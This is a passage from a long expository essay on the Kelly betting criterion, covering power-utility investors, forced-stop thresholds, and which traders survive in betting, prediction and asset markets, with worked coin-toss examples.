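As T grows, the share of heads with the largest exponent dominates expected utility. Log utility is the only power utility for which typical runs determine the result, because the logarithm of wealth changes only in proportion to T, which cannot make up for the exponentially small probability of an atypical run.

Eden and colleagues prove that the best long-run stake for a power-utility investor is always the Kelly fraction for some distorted set of probabilities. For the coin, the distortion raises the odds of heads, 1.5, to the power 1/γ. With γ = 0.5, the odds become 2.25, a 69.2% chance of heads, and the Kelly fraction is 38.5%. With γ = 2, the odds become 1.22, a 55% chance, and the Kelly fraction is 10.1%. These stakes match Mossin's, and the distortion explains why a cautious bettor and a pessimistic one can choose the same stake.

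The runs that contribute most of the agent's expected utility soon become very unlikely. Over 1,000 tosses, more than 97% of the expected utility of the agent with γ = 0.5 comes from runs with at least 664 heads, and the chance of such a run is below one in 50,000. In almost every run, this agent will appear to have bet too much. A power-utility agent acts as if one particular share of heads were certain to occur, so over a long enough horizon they would not give up even a small part of their growth rate for a perfect forecast of the true share.

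Agents can also hope for enormous wealth and fear ruin at the same time. Eden and colleagues consider the utility function w − 1/w, which is close to risk-neutral when wealth is large and close to γ = 2 when wealth is small. If such an agent stakes a fraction f of its wealth on the 60% coin, each toss multiplies the expected value of w by 1 + 0.2f and the expected value of 1/w by 0.6/(1 + f) + 0.4/(1 − f). Over a long horizon, whichever grows faster determines expected utility. The agent therefore raises the stake until the second factor equals the first, at about 37%. An agent who cared only about the expected value of w would stake everything, and one who cared only about the expected value of 1/w would stake 10%. Combining the two does not lead to the Kelly stake of 20%, because neither expected value depends on what typically happens.

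### Goals that do lead to the Kelly fraction

For some goals, typical runs do determine the best bet size. Harry Markowitz, whom Ziemba quotes in reply to Samuelson, suggested that an investor's utility might depend on the growth rate achieved instead of on final wealth. In almost every long run, that rate is close to g(f), so an investor who prefers a higher rate does best in the long run by betting near the Kelly fraction. This argument is correct, but it assumes that the investor considers a thousandfold gain over 100 tosses exactly as good as a millionfold gain over 200, which someone who wants money to spend on a given date has no reason to do.

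A distant target is a more natural goal. Suppose an agent wants to reach some very large sum as soon as possible and considers each extra toss of waiting equally bad. Kelly betting is then close to the best they can do, by Breiman's theorem on waiting times, although their utility is not logarithmic in money. But if the agent instead values the prize about 2% less for every toss they must wait, the best stake on the 60% coin is 38%, the same as for γ = 0.5, because early success is worth enough to justify gambling on a lucky run. The best stake approaches the Kelly stake of 20% only as the discount per toss approaches zero.

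Other defenders of Kelly betting on LessWrong argued that if utility is bounded, a tiny chance of vast wealth cannot dominate expected utility. This argument has some merit. We can treat any increasing utility function that runs from 0 to 1 as a collection of targets, each adding a little utility when wealth reaches it. Breiman's result on targets with a deadline applies to all of them at once, so with enough tosses an agent with bounded utility loses almost no expected utility by staking the Kelly fraction.

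But they may also lose almost nothing by staking a different fraction. Take the bounded utility function w/(1 + w), whose maximum is 1, and a starting wealth of 1. After 1,000 tosses, staking the Kelly fraction of 20% gives an expected utility of about 0.999, and staking 10% gives about 0.99996. The Kelly bettor's shortfall from the maximum is about thirty times larger because that bettor is more likely to end up poor, though the chance is small. As the number of tosses grows, the best fixed stake for an agent with this utility function tends to 10.1%. Eden and colleagues likewise note that rare runs can determine the choices of agents with bounded utility.

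The argument from bounded utility works better if the target rises with the number of bets, so that typical winnings never bring the agent close to maximum utility. Suppose the target is the Kelly bettor's typical wealth after 1,000 tosses. The Kelly bettor reaches it about half the time and someone who stakes 10% reaches it about one time in twenty, so an agent with this target has a strong reason to bet close to Kelly. A fixed target, such as a comfortable retirement, gives no such reason, because after enough favourable bets almost any sensible stake will have paid for it.

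An agent may also abandon expected utility and ignore outcomes whose probability is small enough. By the quantile argument of the previous section, this leads to the Kelly fraction if the series is long enough for the chosen threshold. Demski objected that judging a gamble by a single quantile is a bad rule in general. For instance, someone who looks only at the median does not care how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. But agents may follow a bad rule, so it can still describe their behaviour. Eden and colleagues themselves leave open whether economists stretch expected-utility theory too far when they apply it to very long horizons.

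Even without expected utility, a concern for long-run growth need not lead to the Kelly fraction. Eden and colleagues report Michael Stutzer's (2003) finding that an investor who minimises the probability of falling short of a target growth rate behaves in the long run like someone with power utility. On the 60% coin, an agent with a target of 0.5% a toss should stake about 10%, much like an agent with γ = 2. With a target of 1%, the stake is about 14%. It approaches the Kelly fraction of 20% only as the target approaches 2%, the fastest growth that the coin typically allows.

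### Thresholds that end the betting

The agents so far could keep betting however poor they became. Real bettors often have to stop after heavy losses, because a lender closes their account or their firm shuts down. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, model this with an agent who has log utility and must stop betting if their wealth ever falls to a set threshold. The agent chooses one stake at the start. If they reach the threshold, they lose part of their remaining wealth and all the growth that further betting would have brought.

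Zhang and colleagues prove that, when wealth moves continuously, the best stake is always below the Kelly fraction if wealth can reach the threshold in the time available. Their main example corresponds to a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, for which the Kelly fraction is 10%. Even over a very long horizon, an agent who starts with 2.7 times the threshold should stake about 6.8%, and one who starts with 7.4 times the threshold about 8.3%. In this example, the best stake first falls as the horizon lengthens, because there are more chances to hit the threshold, and then partly recovers without returning to 10%.

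An observer who knew nothing of the threshold would put the low stakes down to taste. On an even-money coin, the relative risk aversion that would explain a stake f without any threshold is

γ = ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln[(1 + f)/(1 − f)].

This gives a γ of about 1.5 for the agent nearer the threshold and 1.2 for the one further away, though both have log utility. Differences in γ between two people may therefore reflect how close each is to being forced out. The size of the effect in practice is uncertain because the model does not let the agent cut its stake near the threshold, as a real bettor could.

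A threshold can also make an agent bolder. Suppose the threshold is $100 and an agent who falls below it always keeps $90. An agent with $105 who stakes 22% and loses would have about $82 without this guarantee, but instead keeps $90. Someone else absorbs part of the loss, much as creditors do when a company with limited liability fails. Zhang and colleagues find that the best stake can then exceed the Kelly fraction, but only when the agent is close to the threshold and a single loss could take wealth below the guaranteed sum.

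## Do Kelly bettors end up with most of the money in a betting market?

In the contest between three groups of coin bettors, the group staking the Kelly fraction soon held most of the wealth, but winning bets paid even money no matter how rich that group became. In a market, traders bet against one another, so as a group grows richer, its bets worsen the odds it gets.

Economists had long assumed that good forecasters would win. Paul Cootner wrote in 1964 that traders who forecast better than average would accumulate wealth, giving their forecasts "greater and greater weight" in the price. Blume and Easley (1992), in *Evolution and market behavior*, were among the first to analyse this process formally, and the Kelly bet turned out to play a special role in it.

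### A market in heads and tails

In the simplest version of their model, traders bet on each toss of the 60% coin by buying heads claims, which pay only if it lands heads, and tails claims, which pay only if it lands tails. Each trader puts a fixed proportion a of their wealth into heads claims and the rest into tails claims. They reinvest everything they receive, though the results would not change if every trader spent the same fraction of it.

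Let total wealth be 1, and let trader i own a share w_i of it. There is one heads claim and one tails claim, which traders can divide as finely as they like, and the winning claim pays out the whole of total wealth. Trader i spends a_i w_i on heads. Since the traders together buy exactly one heads claim, its price m is the total they spend on it:

m = Σ a_i w_i.

The price is therefore the average of the traders' betting proportions, weighted by their wealth. The tails claim costs 1 − m. Trader i has bought a fraction a_i w_i / m of the heads claim, so the trader's wealth share becomes

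a_i w_i / m after heads, and (1 − a_i) w_i / (1 − m) after tails.

A trader gains if they put a larger proportion of their wealth on the actual result than the average dollar in the market.

A Kelly bettor in this market bets in proportion to his probabilities and ignores the prices, as in Kelly's horse race without a racetrack cut, so a_i is the probability he gives to heads. The rule for heads then has the same form as Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Suppose a statistician is unsure which of several forecasters is right and gives forecaster i a prior probability of w_i. After a head, the statistician multiplies w_i by the probability that forecaster gave to heads, then divides by the average of all the forecasters' probabilities, weighted by the priors, which gives a_i w_i / m. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, conclude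 that wealth shares evolve exactly like this statistician's beliefs and that the price equals the statistician's forecast of the next toss, even if no trader revises a belief.

### Relative entropy

To find out who wins in the long run, we can compare two traders. Each head multiplies the ratio of their wealth by a₁/a₂, and each tail multiplies it by (1 − a₁)/(1 − a₂). The price has cancelled out. By the law of large numbers, the logarithm of the ratio grows per round at a rate that settles towards

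p ln(a₁/a₂) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − a₁)/(1 − a₂)],

where p is the true probability of heads. This equals D(a₂) − D(a₁), where

D(a) = p ln(p/a) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − a)].

D is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and a trader's proportions, which is zero if they match and positive otherwise. Of any two traders, the one with the lower relative entropy ends up with all of their combined wealth. A Kelly bettor with correct beliefs has a relative entropy of zero, so he drives out every trader who keeps to different fixed proportions.

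Suppose one trader divides her wealth 60:40 between heads and tails and another divides his 50:50. They start with equal wealth, so the price of heads is 0.55. A head raises the first trader's share from 50% to 54.5%, and a tail lowers it to 44.4%. Her relative entropy is zero and his is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.0201.

After 200 rounds with the typical 120 heads, she holds e^(200 × 0.0201), or about 56, times as much as he does. Her share is 98%, and the price of heads has risen to 0.598. In about 9% of runs, however, she is still behind after 200 rounds.

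The figure of 0.0201 is also the growth rate of a Kelly bettor on the same coin at even money. In the market, though, the winner's wealth cannot keep growing at that rate, because she began with half of all the wealth and can at most double her money. At the opening price, her wealth grows by about 0.5% a round and her rival's shrinks by 1.5%. As the price approaches 0.6, her growth rate approaches zero, because nobody is left to offer her good odds.

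If no trader has the right proportions, the trader with the lowest relative entropy still wins. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote the economist Armen Alchian's remark that "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". That trader's success can make the price less accurate. Suppose a 50:50 trader and a 70:30 trader start with equal wealth on the 60% coin. The price is then 0.6, which is correct. Both traders are wrong by ten percentage points, but the 70:30 trader has slightly higher relative entropy, 0.0226 compared with 0.0201. Her share of the wealth eventually shrinks towards zero, and the price moves to 0.5. This happens very slowly, and the 50:50 trader needs about 78,000 rounds to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

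Traders can also tie. On a fair coin, a trader who splits bets 60:40 between heads and tails has the same relative entropy as one who splits them 40:60, so the logarithm of their wealth ratio is equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount on each toss. Each trader repeatedly comes close to ruin and repeatedly holds nearly all the wealth. Blume (2011), in *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets*, finds that when several traders tie for the lowest relative entropy in a market with four or more possible outcomes, those whose proportions lie between the others' vanish and only the most extreme survive.

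The robust result for Kelly betting applies to traders whose proportions do not depend on prices, and it extends to some assets that pay in more than one state. In their survey, Blume and Easley describe work by Rabah Amir, Igor Evstigneev and colleagues on more general one-period assets, where an investor who follows the generalised Kelly rule drives out all others whose rules ignore current prices. In the coin market, this rule is the same as the Kelly bet, because each claim's expected share of the payout is the probability of its state.

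### Betting proportions and motives

As with the coin bettors, a trader's reasons for choosing 60:40 don't affect the result. A trader with accurate beliefs but a different attitude to risk may choose other proportions and lose wealth relative to one who chooses 60:40.

Suppose a trader believes that heads has probability b, has power utility, and looks only one round ahead. Bottazzi and Dindo (2013), in *Selection in asset markets*, give a formula for the proportion a that such a trader puts into heads, which we can write in terms of odds:

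a/(1 − a) = [b/(1 − b)]^(1/γ) × [m/(1 − m)]^(1 − 1/γ).

When γ = 1, the trader's proportion does not depend on the price and a = b, which is the Kelly bet. When γ is above 1, the proportion lies between the trader's belief and the price. When γ is below 1, it lies beyond the belief, on the side away from the price.

When total wealth is the same after heads and tails and all traders hold the same belief, the price equals that belief. The traders then all divide their wealth in the same way, whatever their γ, so their wealth shares never change. A log trader therefore does not drive out a more cautious trader who agrees with him about the coin.

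But total wealth may depend on the result, as farmers' wealth depends on the harvest. Suppose it is twice as large after heads as after tails. The rule for wealth shares stays the same, and a log trader with correct beliefs still puts 60% into heads. A trader with γ = 2 and the same beliefs wants more protection against tails, and at a heads price of 0.6 puts only 51.5% into heads. This trader's relative entropy is about 0.015, so their wealth share shrinks by about 1.5% a round in a typical run and eventually vanishes.

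Suppose another trader with γ = 2 wrongly thinks that heads has a 75% chance. At a price of 0.6, his optimism exactly offsets his caution, and he puts 60% into heads. When he trades with the log trader, he keeps his share of the wealth. If he trades only with the equally cautious trader whose beliefs are correct, he ends up with all of it. This is an example of Blume and Easley's general finding that fully rational traders can lose their wealth to traders whose rules are inconsistent with rationality. The trader who loses her wealth has not made a mistake by her own standards, since she bought the protection she wanted at a price she was willing to pay.

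Bottazzi and Dindo show that when beliefs differ, the outcome can depend on luck or never settle, even if total wealth is constant. In one of their examples, the coin is fair, but a log trader thinks heads has a 25% chance and a bolder trader with γ = 0.5 thinks it has a 65% chance. The bolder trader's belief is closer to the truth. But if the log trader holds most of the wealth, the price of heads is near 0.25, which looks so cheap to the bolder trader that she puts 91% of her wealth into it. The log trader puts in 25%, which is much closer to 50%, so the bolder trader tends to lose. If the bolder trader holds most of the wealth instead, the price is near 0.65, she puts about 65% of her wealth into heads, and the log trader tends to lose. Whichever trader gets well ahead early is likely to end up with everything. In two simulations that began with equal wealth, each trader won once.

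In another example, a cautious trader with γ = 2 believes the probability is 25%, and a trader with log utility believes it is 65%. When the log trader is rich, the price is near 0.65, which raises the cautious trader's proportion to 44%, closer to the truth than the log trader's 65%. When the cautious trader is rich, the price is near 0.25 and the log trader's proportion is closer to the truth. The poorer trader therefore tends to gain, so neither vanishes and the price fluctuates forever. The log trader fails to dominate a rival with worse beliefs because log utility leads to the winning proportions only when the beliefs are right.

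The most cautious trader holds heads and tails claims in proportion to their prices, much as an index fund holds shares. This trader's share of wealth never changes, whatever the others do. Suppose such a trader owns half of the wealth in the market on our 60% coin, and a Kelly bettor and a 50:50 trader own a quarter each. The Kelly bettor eventually takes all of the 50:50 trader's wealth, but then owns only half of the total.

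A Kelly bettor with correct beliefs can expect to take the wealth of traders who keep making bad bets, but not necessarily the wealth of traders who agree with him or follow the price.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade claims that pay a dollar if some event happens, such as a candidate winning an election. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, asked how well the price would forecast the event if every trader were a Kelly bettor. Their traders keep some money in cash. A trader who gives the event probability b when the price is m stakes a fraction (b − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on it if b is higher than m, and bets against it if b is lower. Traders end up with the same wealth as if they had spread all their money over claims for and against the event, so the price is again the wealth-weighted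 average of beliefs, and wealth again follows Bayes' rule.

Beygelzimer and colleagues judged forecasts by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual result, summed over all rounds. Their main result is that regret, the amount by which the price's total loss exceeds the best trader's, is at most ln(1/w), where w is the best trader's starting share of the wealth.

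The proof is short. At each round, a trader's wealth is multiplied by the probability the trader gave to the result, divided by the probability implied by the price. After many rounds, final wealth is therefore

w × (probability the trader gave to the whole sequence) / (probability the prices gave to it).

The trader's final share of the wealth is at most one, because nobody can own more than the whole market. The probability of the sequence implied by the prices is therefore at least w times the trader's probability, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

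With 100 equally rich traders, regret is at most ln 100, or about 4.6, however many rounds the market runs. The bound holds even if the events have no stable probabilities, an adversary chooses the results, or the traders change their beliefs from round to round. But regret only compares the price with the best trader in the market, who may be a poor forecaster.

The researchers also simulated 100 Kelly bettors with equal starting wealth and fixed beliefs about an event's probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1. After 15 rounds, in which the event happened ten times, wealth was concentrated among bettors who put the probability near two-thirds. The distribution of wealth across beliefs almost exactly matched the beliefs of a Bayesian who started with no idea of the probability and saw the same 15 results. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the observed frequency of the event,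 even though no bettor's beliefs changed.

This assumes that everyone bets the Kelly way, so it does not explain how such a population might arise. Beygelzimer and colleagues acknowledge that in a market where only some traders are Kelly bettors, those bettors may accumulate wealth even though other traders forecast better, and the price may then be less accurate.

### Fractional Kelly as a compromise with the price

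Gamblers usually defend fractional Kelly as a way to reduce swings or to guard against errors in their own estimates. Beygelzimer and colleagues found a neat interpretation of this habit. A trader who stakes a fraction c of the Kelly fraction bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor with the belief

cb + (1 − c)m,

which is a weighted average of the trader's own belief and the price. That is why, at even money, half Kelly on a 60% belief and full Kelly on a 55% belief are both a 10% stake. Fractional Kelly can therefore be a sign of modesty about one's beliefs and not of a stronger dislike of risk.

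It often makes sense for bettors to give the market price some weight alongside their own beliefs. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite an online sports forecasting contest in which the plain average of all forecasts did better than 99.7% of participants. In theory, a rational trader facing other rational traders should give their own belief no weight, since the price already reflects what everyone knows, but if everyone did this, nobody would trade.

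This interpretation also changes how full Kelly compares with half Kelly. At fixed odds, the full Kelly bettor's lead over the half Kelly bettor eventually grows without limit. In the market, a half Kelly bettor with correct beliefs always bets in proportions halfway between the price and the true probabilities, so his expected log wealth rises whenever the price is wrong. Since his wealth cannot exceed the whole market, it must settle at some positive level. As the price approaches the true probabilities, he and the full Kelly bettor stop winning money from each other.

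Beygelzimer and colleagues claim that a Kelly bettor will eventually dominate any non-Kelly bettor whose forecasts are equally good or worse. This claim is too strong, at least in their own market, because the half Kelly bettor has equally good forecasts and keeps a share of the money.

Fractional betting slows the movement of wealth. When the researchers repeated their simulation with 100 traders who staked only a fifth of the Kelly fraction, wealth stayed much more evenly spread after 150 rounds. The price was also more volatile than the observed frequency. It behaved roughly like a forecast that gives each past result 4% less weight each round, though the researchers chose the 4% by hand to fit the data.

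### Relative wealth over a limited number of bets

If wealth shares decide who wins, a trader might aim directly for a large share. In *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion*, Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018) asked what such a trader should do when the number of bets is limited. They considered two investors who face the same fixed returns, so neither can move the odds. One knows the other's strategy and chooses a fixed stake to maximise her expected share of their final combined wealth.

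If her rival stakes the Kelly fraction, she should do the same, whatever the number of bets and their starting wealth. Two investors who both care only about relative wealth can thus settle on Kelly betting, since neither gains by changing. If the rival stakes some other fraction, her best reply is generally not the Kelly fraction and depends on how rich she is. The table applies the formula for her best reply to a single toss of the 60% coin at even money, where the Kelly fraction is 20%.

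| Her share of wealth before the toss | Her best stake if the rival stakes 10% | Her best stake if the rival stakes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 16% | 24% |

An investor who is poorer than her rival should depart from the Kelly fraction in the opposite direction to him. She has little to lose, and she gains most when the coin favours her and not him. If she is richer, she should lean towards his stake to protect her lead. Lo and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for any number of bets if the rival's stake is close enough to the Kelly fraction. They also prove that if both depart from it in the same direction, she should never go further than he does.

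The gain from departing from Kelly can be small. An investor who starts with 20% of the wealth against a rival staking 10% can expect a share of 20.13% after one toss if she stakes the Kelly fraction, and 20.20% if she stakes 35%, the fraction that maximises her expected share.

Even over a long series of bets, her best stake can differ from the Kelly fraction. If the two start with equal wealth and the rival stakes 10% for 1,000 tosses, her best fixed stake is about 16%, which gives her an expected final share of about 95%, compared with 92% at the Kelly fraction. Staking closer to her rival slows her growth but makes an unlucky run less likely to leave her behind, and extending an already large lead would add little to her share.

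If betting continues forever, a bettor's share of the wealth approaches 100% as long as her stake has a higher growth rate than her rival's. Against a rival who stakes 10%, any stake from just above 10% to just under 30% is enough. An investor who wants to own nearly everything therefore only has to grow her wealth faster than her actual competitors do, and may have no reason to find the Kelly fraction unless one of them is already close to it.

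## Does that still hold when traders choose how much to save and cannot insure every risk?

In the coin market, all traders reinvested the same fraction of their wealth, so only their bets could separate them. Suppose instead that a Kelly bettor with correct beliefs reinvests 95% of his wealth each round and spends the rest, while a trader who wrongly thinks the coin is fair reinvests 98%. Each round now multiplies the ratio of her wealth to his by 0.98/0.95, on top of the effect of their bets. Her mistake still costs her 0.0201 a round in log wealth, so the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

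ln(0.98/0.95) − 0.0201 = 0.0311 − 0.0201 = 0.0110.

If they start with the same wealth, she has about 80 times as much as he does after 400 rounds with the typical share of heads. He would have to reinvest just over 96% to keep up with her.

A Kelly bettor can therefore lose everything to someone who bets worse but spends less. How often we should expect this depends on why people save.

### Patience and accurate beliefs

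Economists usually assume that people save because they care about later spending, though less than about spending now. A trader with a discount factor of 0.95 gives next round's utility 95% of the weight of this round's. With log utility, such a trader reinvests exactly 95% of wealth, regardless of prices or their beliefs about the coin. The two traders above could therefore both have log utility and differ only in patience and beliefs.

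Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and found that, among those with the same discount factor, the ones who predict accurately prosper most. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives when the allocation is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Markets in which people can trade every risk produce such allocations.

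We can see why from the traders' own choices. Let h be a particular sequence of t tosses, and let q(h) be the price, paid at the start, of one dollar delivered if h occurs. Trader i has discount factor β_i, gives h the probability b_i(h), and plans to spend c_i(h) if it occurs. The trader buys spending for each sequence until the last dollar is worth its price, so

β_i^t × b_i(h) × u_i′(c_i(h)) = k_i q(h),

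where u_i′ is the utility of an extra dollar of spending and k_i is a constant that depends on how rich the trader is. Both traders face the same price, so dividing one trader's condition by the other's removes it:

u₁′(c₁)/u₂′(c₂) = (k₁/k₂) × (β₂/β₁)^t × b₂(h)/b₁(h).

By the law of large numbers, the logarithm of the right-hand side, divided by t, settles towards

[ln β₂ − D(b₂)] − [ln β₁ − D(b₁)],

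where D is again the relative entropy between the true probabilities and a trader's beliefs. If this is positive, trader 1's extra dollar becomes infinitely more valuable than trader 2's. Total wealth is bounded, so trader 2 cannot be spending without limit, and an extra dollar is always worth something to trader 2. An extra dollar must therefore become infinitely valuable to trader 1, which with power utility happens only if trader 1's spending falls to zero.

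Risk aversion affects how fast trader 1's spending falls, but it does not appear in the condition that decides who vanishes. In the previous section, total wealth was twice as large after heads as after tails, and a trader with γ = 2 and correct beliefs lost everything to a log trader. She looked only one round ahead and saved the same fraction as everyone else. If both traders plan ahead and are equally patient, the ratio u₁′/u₂′ never changes and both survive, so the Kelly bettor no longer ends up with all the wealth. Suppose they spend 50 each after tails, when there is 100 to spend. After heads, when there is 200, the cautious trader always spends 78 and the log trader 122. The cautious trader's portfolio still grows more slowly, but she makes up for this by saving a larger share of her wealth on average.

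When traders choose how much to save and can insure every risk, selection favours accurate beliefs and patience but not log utility. A Kelly bettor with correct beliefs survives if nobody is more patient, but so does any other trader with correct beliefs and the same patience.

Traders can also learn. Blume and Easley found that, other things equal, the market selects for Bayesian learners who do not rule out the truth at the start, and among these for learners who have fewer unknowns to estimate. Suppose a log trader starts by treating every value of the coin's probability of heads as equally likely, and updates after each toss. An equally patient log trader who started with the same wealth but always knew the probability has 26 times as much after 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, and typically about 81 times as much after 10,000 tosses. The learner's share of wealth does shrink towards zero,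 but extremely slowly. A trader who never learns and stays at 50:50 does far worse, typically falling behind the informed trader by a factor of more than 500 million after only 1,000 tosses. A learner who also allows the chance of heads to depend on the previous toss has two numbers to estimate, and falls behind the learner who estimates only one.

### A growing economy

The argument above assumed that total wealth is limited. If wealth keeps growing, the winner's spending grows too, and the value of an extra dollar to the winner falls at a rate that depends on γ, so risk aversion matters again. In *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, Yan (2008) studied a growing economy in which some investors are wrong about its average growth rate. He proved that an investor survives only if he has the lowest "survival index", which combines the accuracy of his beliefs, his patience and his relative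 risk aversion.

For power utility, the same first-order conditions show how such an index works. Let x_i be the typical growth rate of trader i's spending. Taking logarithms and dividing by time, we find that

discount rate + D + γ x_i

must be the same number for every trader, where the discount rate is −ln β. Nobody's spending can outgrow the whole economy for ever. The trader who keeps up with the economy is therefore the one for whom

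discount rate + D + γ × (growth rate of the economy)

is lowest, and everyone else's spending grows more slowly.

Suppose an economy typically grows by 2% a year, and two traders are equally patient and have correct beliefs. A trader with γ = 3 has an index 0.04 higher than a log trader's, so the log trader wins. This happens because power utility uses γ to measure two attitudes. Someone with a high γ dislikes risk, but also dislikes having little now and plenty later, and so saves less when the future looks richer than the present. For the same reason, the log trader loses to a bolder trader. A trader with γ = 0.5 has an index 0.01 lower than the log trader's, and in a typical run the log trader's share halves about every 70 years. The log trader has the fastest-growing portfolio, but the bolder trader saves more. In an economy that shrank, the more cautious trader would win.

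Mistakes about growth can matter less than these differences. If the economy's growth has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points a year, the beliefs of a trader who overstates average growth by e points have a relative entropy of e²/18 a year, or 0.014 for an overstatement of half a point. A log trader could overstate growth by up to about 0.85 points and still drive out a trader with γ = 3 and correct beliefs.

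Selection between such beliefs is also slow. Suppose two log traders are equally patient, but one has correct beliefs and the other overstates growth by half a percentage point. The second trader's wealth relative to the first's typically halves every 50 years, and it takes about 390 years for the first to have a 95% chance of having gained wealth relative to the second. If both have γ = 3, they bet less against each other and the halving takes 150 years. At these rates, we cannot infer much from market selection about who owns most of the wealth after a century of trading.

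### Separating risk from timing

Many economists who study asset prices use recursive preferences, which measure dislike of risk separately from willingness to shift spending between dates, called the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. With power utility, this elasticity always equals 1/γ. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) lets the two vary separately and finds that, for a wide range of plausible values, traders with less accurate beliefs survive alongside better forecasters or even drive them out.

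He asked what happens when one trader has almost nothing. The other trader then sets prices, and the poor trader survives only if her wealth grows faster than the other's. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a worked exposition of the model, divides the difference in their growth rates into three parts. An optimist holds more of the risky asset and earns the extra return for its risk. Her more extreme portfolio also has more volatile returns, which lowers the growth of her log wealth. Finally, she expects high returns, which makes her save more if her elasticity is above one. With power utility, the three parts always add up to slower growth for the trader with less accurate beliefs, provided both traders have the same γ and are equally patient.

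Suppose both traders have γ = 10 and an elasticity of 1.5, and growth again has a standard deviation of 3 points. One trader's beliefs are correct, and the other overstates growth by 0.3 points a year. Under QuantEcon's formulas, when the optimist is nearly broke, her wealth grows 0.44% a year faster than her rival's. About three-fifths of this difference comes from her portfolio and the rest from her saving. When the trader with correct beliefs is nearly broke, his wealth grows 0.30% a year more slowly than hers, so she eventually holds all the wealth. If she instead understates growth by 0.3 points, he eventually holds all of it.

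The better forecaster can survive if the optimist makes a larger mistake. If she overstates growth by 1.5 points, both survive. Once she is rich, she pushes the price of the risky asset so high that betting against it looks very profitable to her rival, which makes him save more. In the paper's 2013 version, Borovička describes such a trader as able to "outsave" extinction. QuantEcon shows that both traders can survive only if γ is greater than one divided by the elasticity. If γ is smaller than that, chance may determine which trader ends up with all the wealth.

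The problem remains even when traders invest as they would under log utility. With γ = 1 and an elasticity of 1.5, both traders choose the portfolio that maximises expected log wealth under their own beliefs, yet an optimist who overstates growth by 0.1 points survives alongside the trader who is right. Each trader, when poor, gains on the other by only two or three hundredths of a percent a year, though.

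One weakness of the model is that its traders never revise their beliefs. This may not matter much for small errors, because it would take about 270 years of data to reject an error of 0.3 points with 95% confidence. Rejecting an error of 1.5 points would take about 11 years, so a trader who kept making it would have to ignore plain evidence. The cases in which slightly optimistic traders win are therefore easier to believe than those in which traders with very different beliefs coexist forever.

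### Risks that nobody can trade

In the models so far, a trader with wrong beliefs can always bet on those beliefs, and she loses money to the other traders by doing so. If some bets are unavailable, her mistake may cost her nothing. Blume and Easley showed that in such incomplete markets, utility functions can affect who survives, and selection for accurate beliefs can fail.

Consider farmers who can save only by planting seed. Each sack yields 1.5 sacks in a good year, which has probability 0.6, and 0.9 in a bad year. Everyone's seed does equally well, and nobody can bet on the harvest. A farmer with power utility and discount factor β then replants a constant fraction s of her seed, where

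s^γ = β × E[R^(1−γ)]

and R is the yield. Suppose that two farmers have β = 0.95 and γ = 2. The one who knows the true probability replants 89.6%. The other thinks that good and bad years are equally likely, so she puts more aside and replants 91.9%. Her wealth grows 2.6% a year faster than his in good years and bad, and after a century she has 13 times as much for every sack that they each began with. If they could bet on the harvest, her pessimism would lose her money and he would eventually own almost everything.

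This affects who ends up rich, though Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé (2008), in *Evolutionary Finance*, call it "oversaving" and treat it as a distraction from the question of which investments do best. Farmers with γ below 1 save more when they are optimistic, so a pessimist does not always win. Log utility lies between the two cases, and a log farmer replants 95% whatever he believes. Two equally patient log farmers therefore keep their shares of the wealth even if one of them is wrong.

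Missing markets can also protect people with poor judgement by limiting how much they can bet. Rieger (2018), in *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, simulated an economy in which households could borrow only against collateral, and found that households without rational expectations survived. Borovička notes, however, that missing markets prevent extinction only if their absence stops people from placing their bad bets.

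If a trader with correct beliefs maximises the expected logarithm of his wealth at current prices, and saves at least as large a fraction as every rival, then the expected ratio of any rival's wealth to his never rises, as in the results on repeated bets. No rival can therefore become infinitely richer than he is. This holds even when traders cannot insure every risk. But he must know the probabilities of next year's prices as well as next year's payouts, and those prices depend on what everyone else does.

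### The generalised Kelly rule

The generalised Kelly rule does not require price forecasts, because it divides wealth among assets according only to their expected shares of future payouts. Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé proved that it is the only fixed rule that survives from every starting point and drives out all other fixed rules (*Globally Evolutionarily Stable Portfolio Rules*).

In the model, investors trade assets, such as shares, that pay dividends indefinitely. Each investor keeps a fixed proportion of invested wealth in each asset, and their combined spending determines the prices. Nobody can borrow money or sell assets they don't own. The dividends depend on independent random events whose probabilities never change, and no asset duplicates a combination of the others. There may be far more possible events than assets, so the theorem also covers markets in which people cannot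 insure every risk.

Suppose the only assets are an orchard and a vineyard. The orchard pays three-quarters of all dividends when our 60% coin lands heads and one-quarter when it lands tails. Its expected share is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55, so an investor following the rule puts 55% of wealth into the orchard and 45% into the vineyard. The split is the same even if total dividends are twice as large after heads, because the rule averages the orchard's share of dividends, not the amount it pays.

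The proof is easiest to follow for assets that pay once and expire. Let asset k pay a share R_k of all payouts, let r_k be the expected value of that share, and let p_k be the asset's share of the market's total price. An investor who follows the rule has a share of total wealth that is multiplied each round by

Σ R_k × (r_k/p_k).

The payout shares R_k add up to one, so this is a weighted average of the ratios r_k/p_k. The logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms, so the expected logarithm of the multiplier is at least

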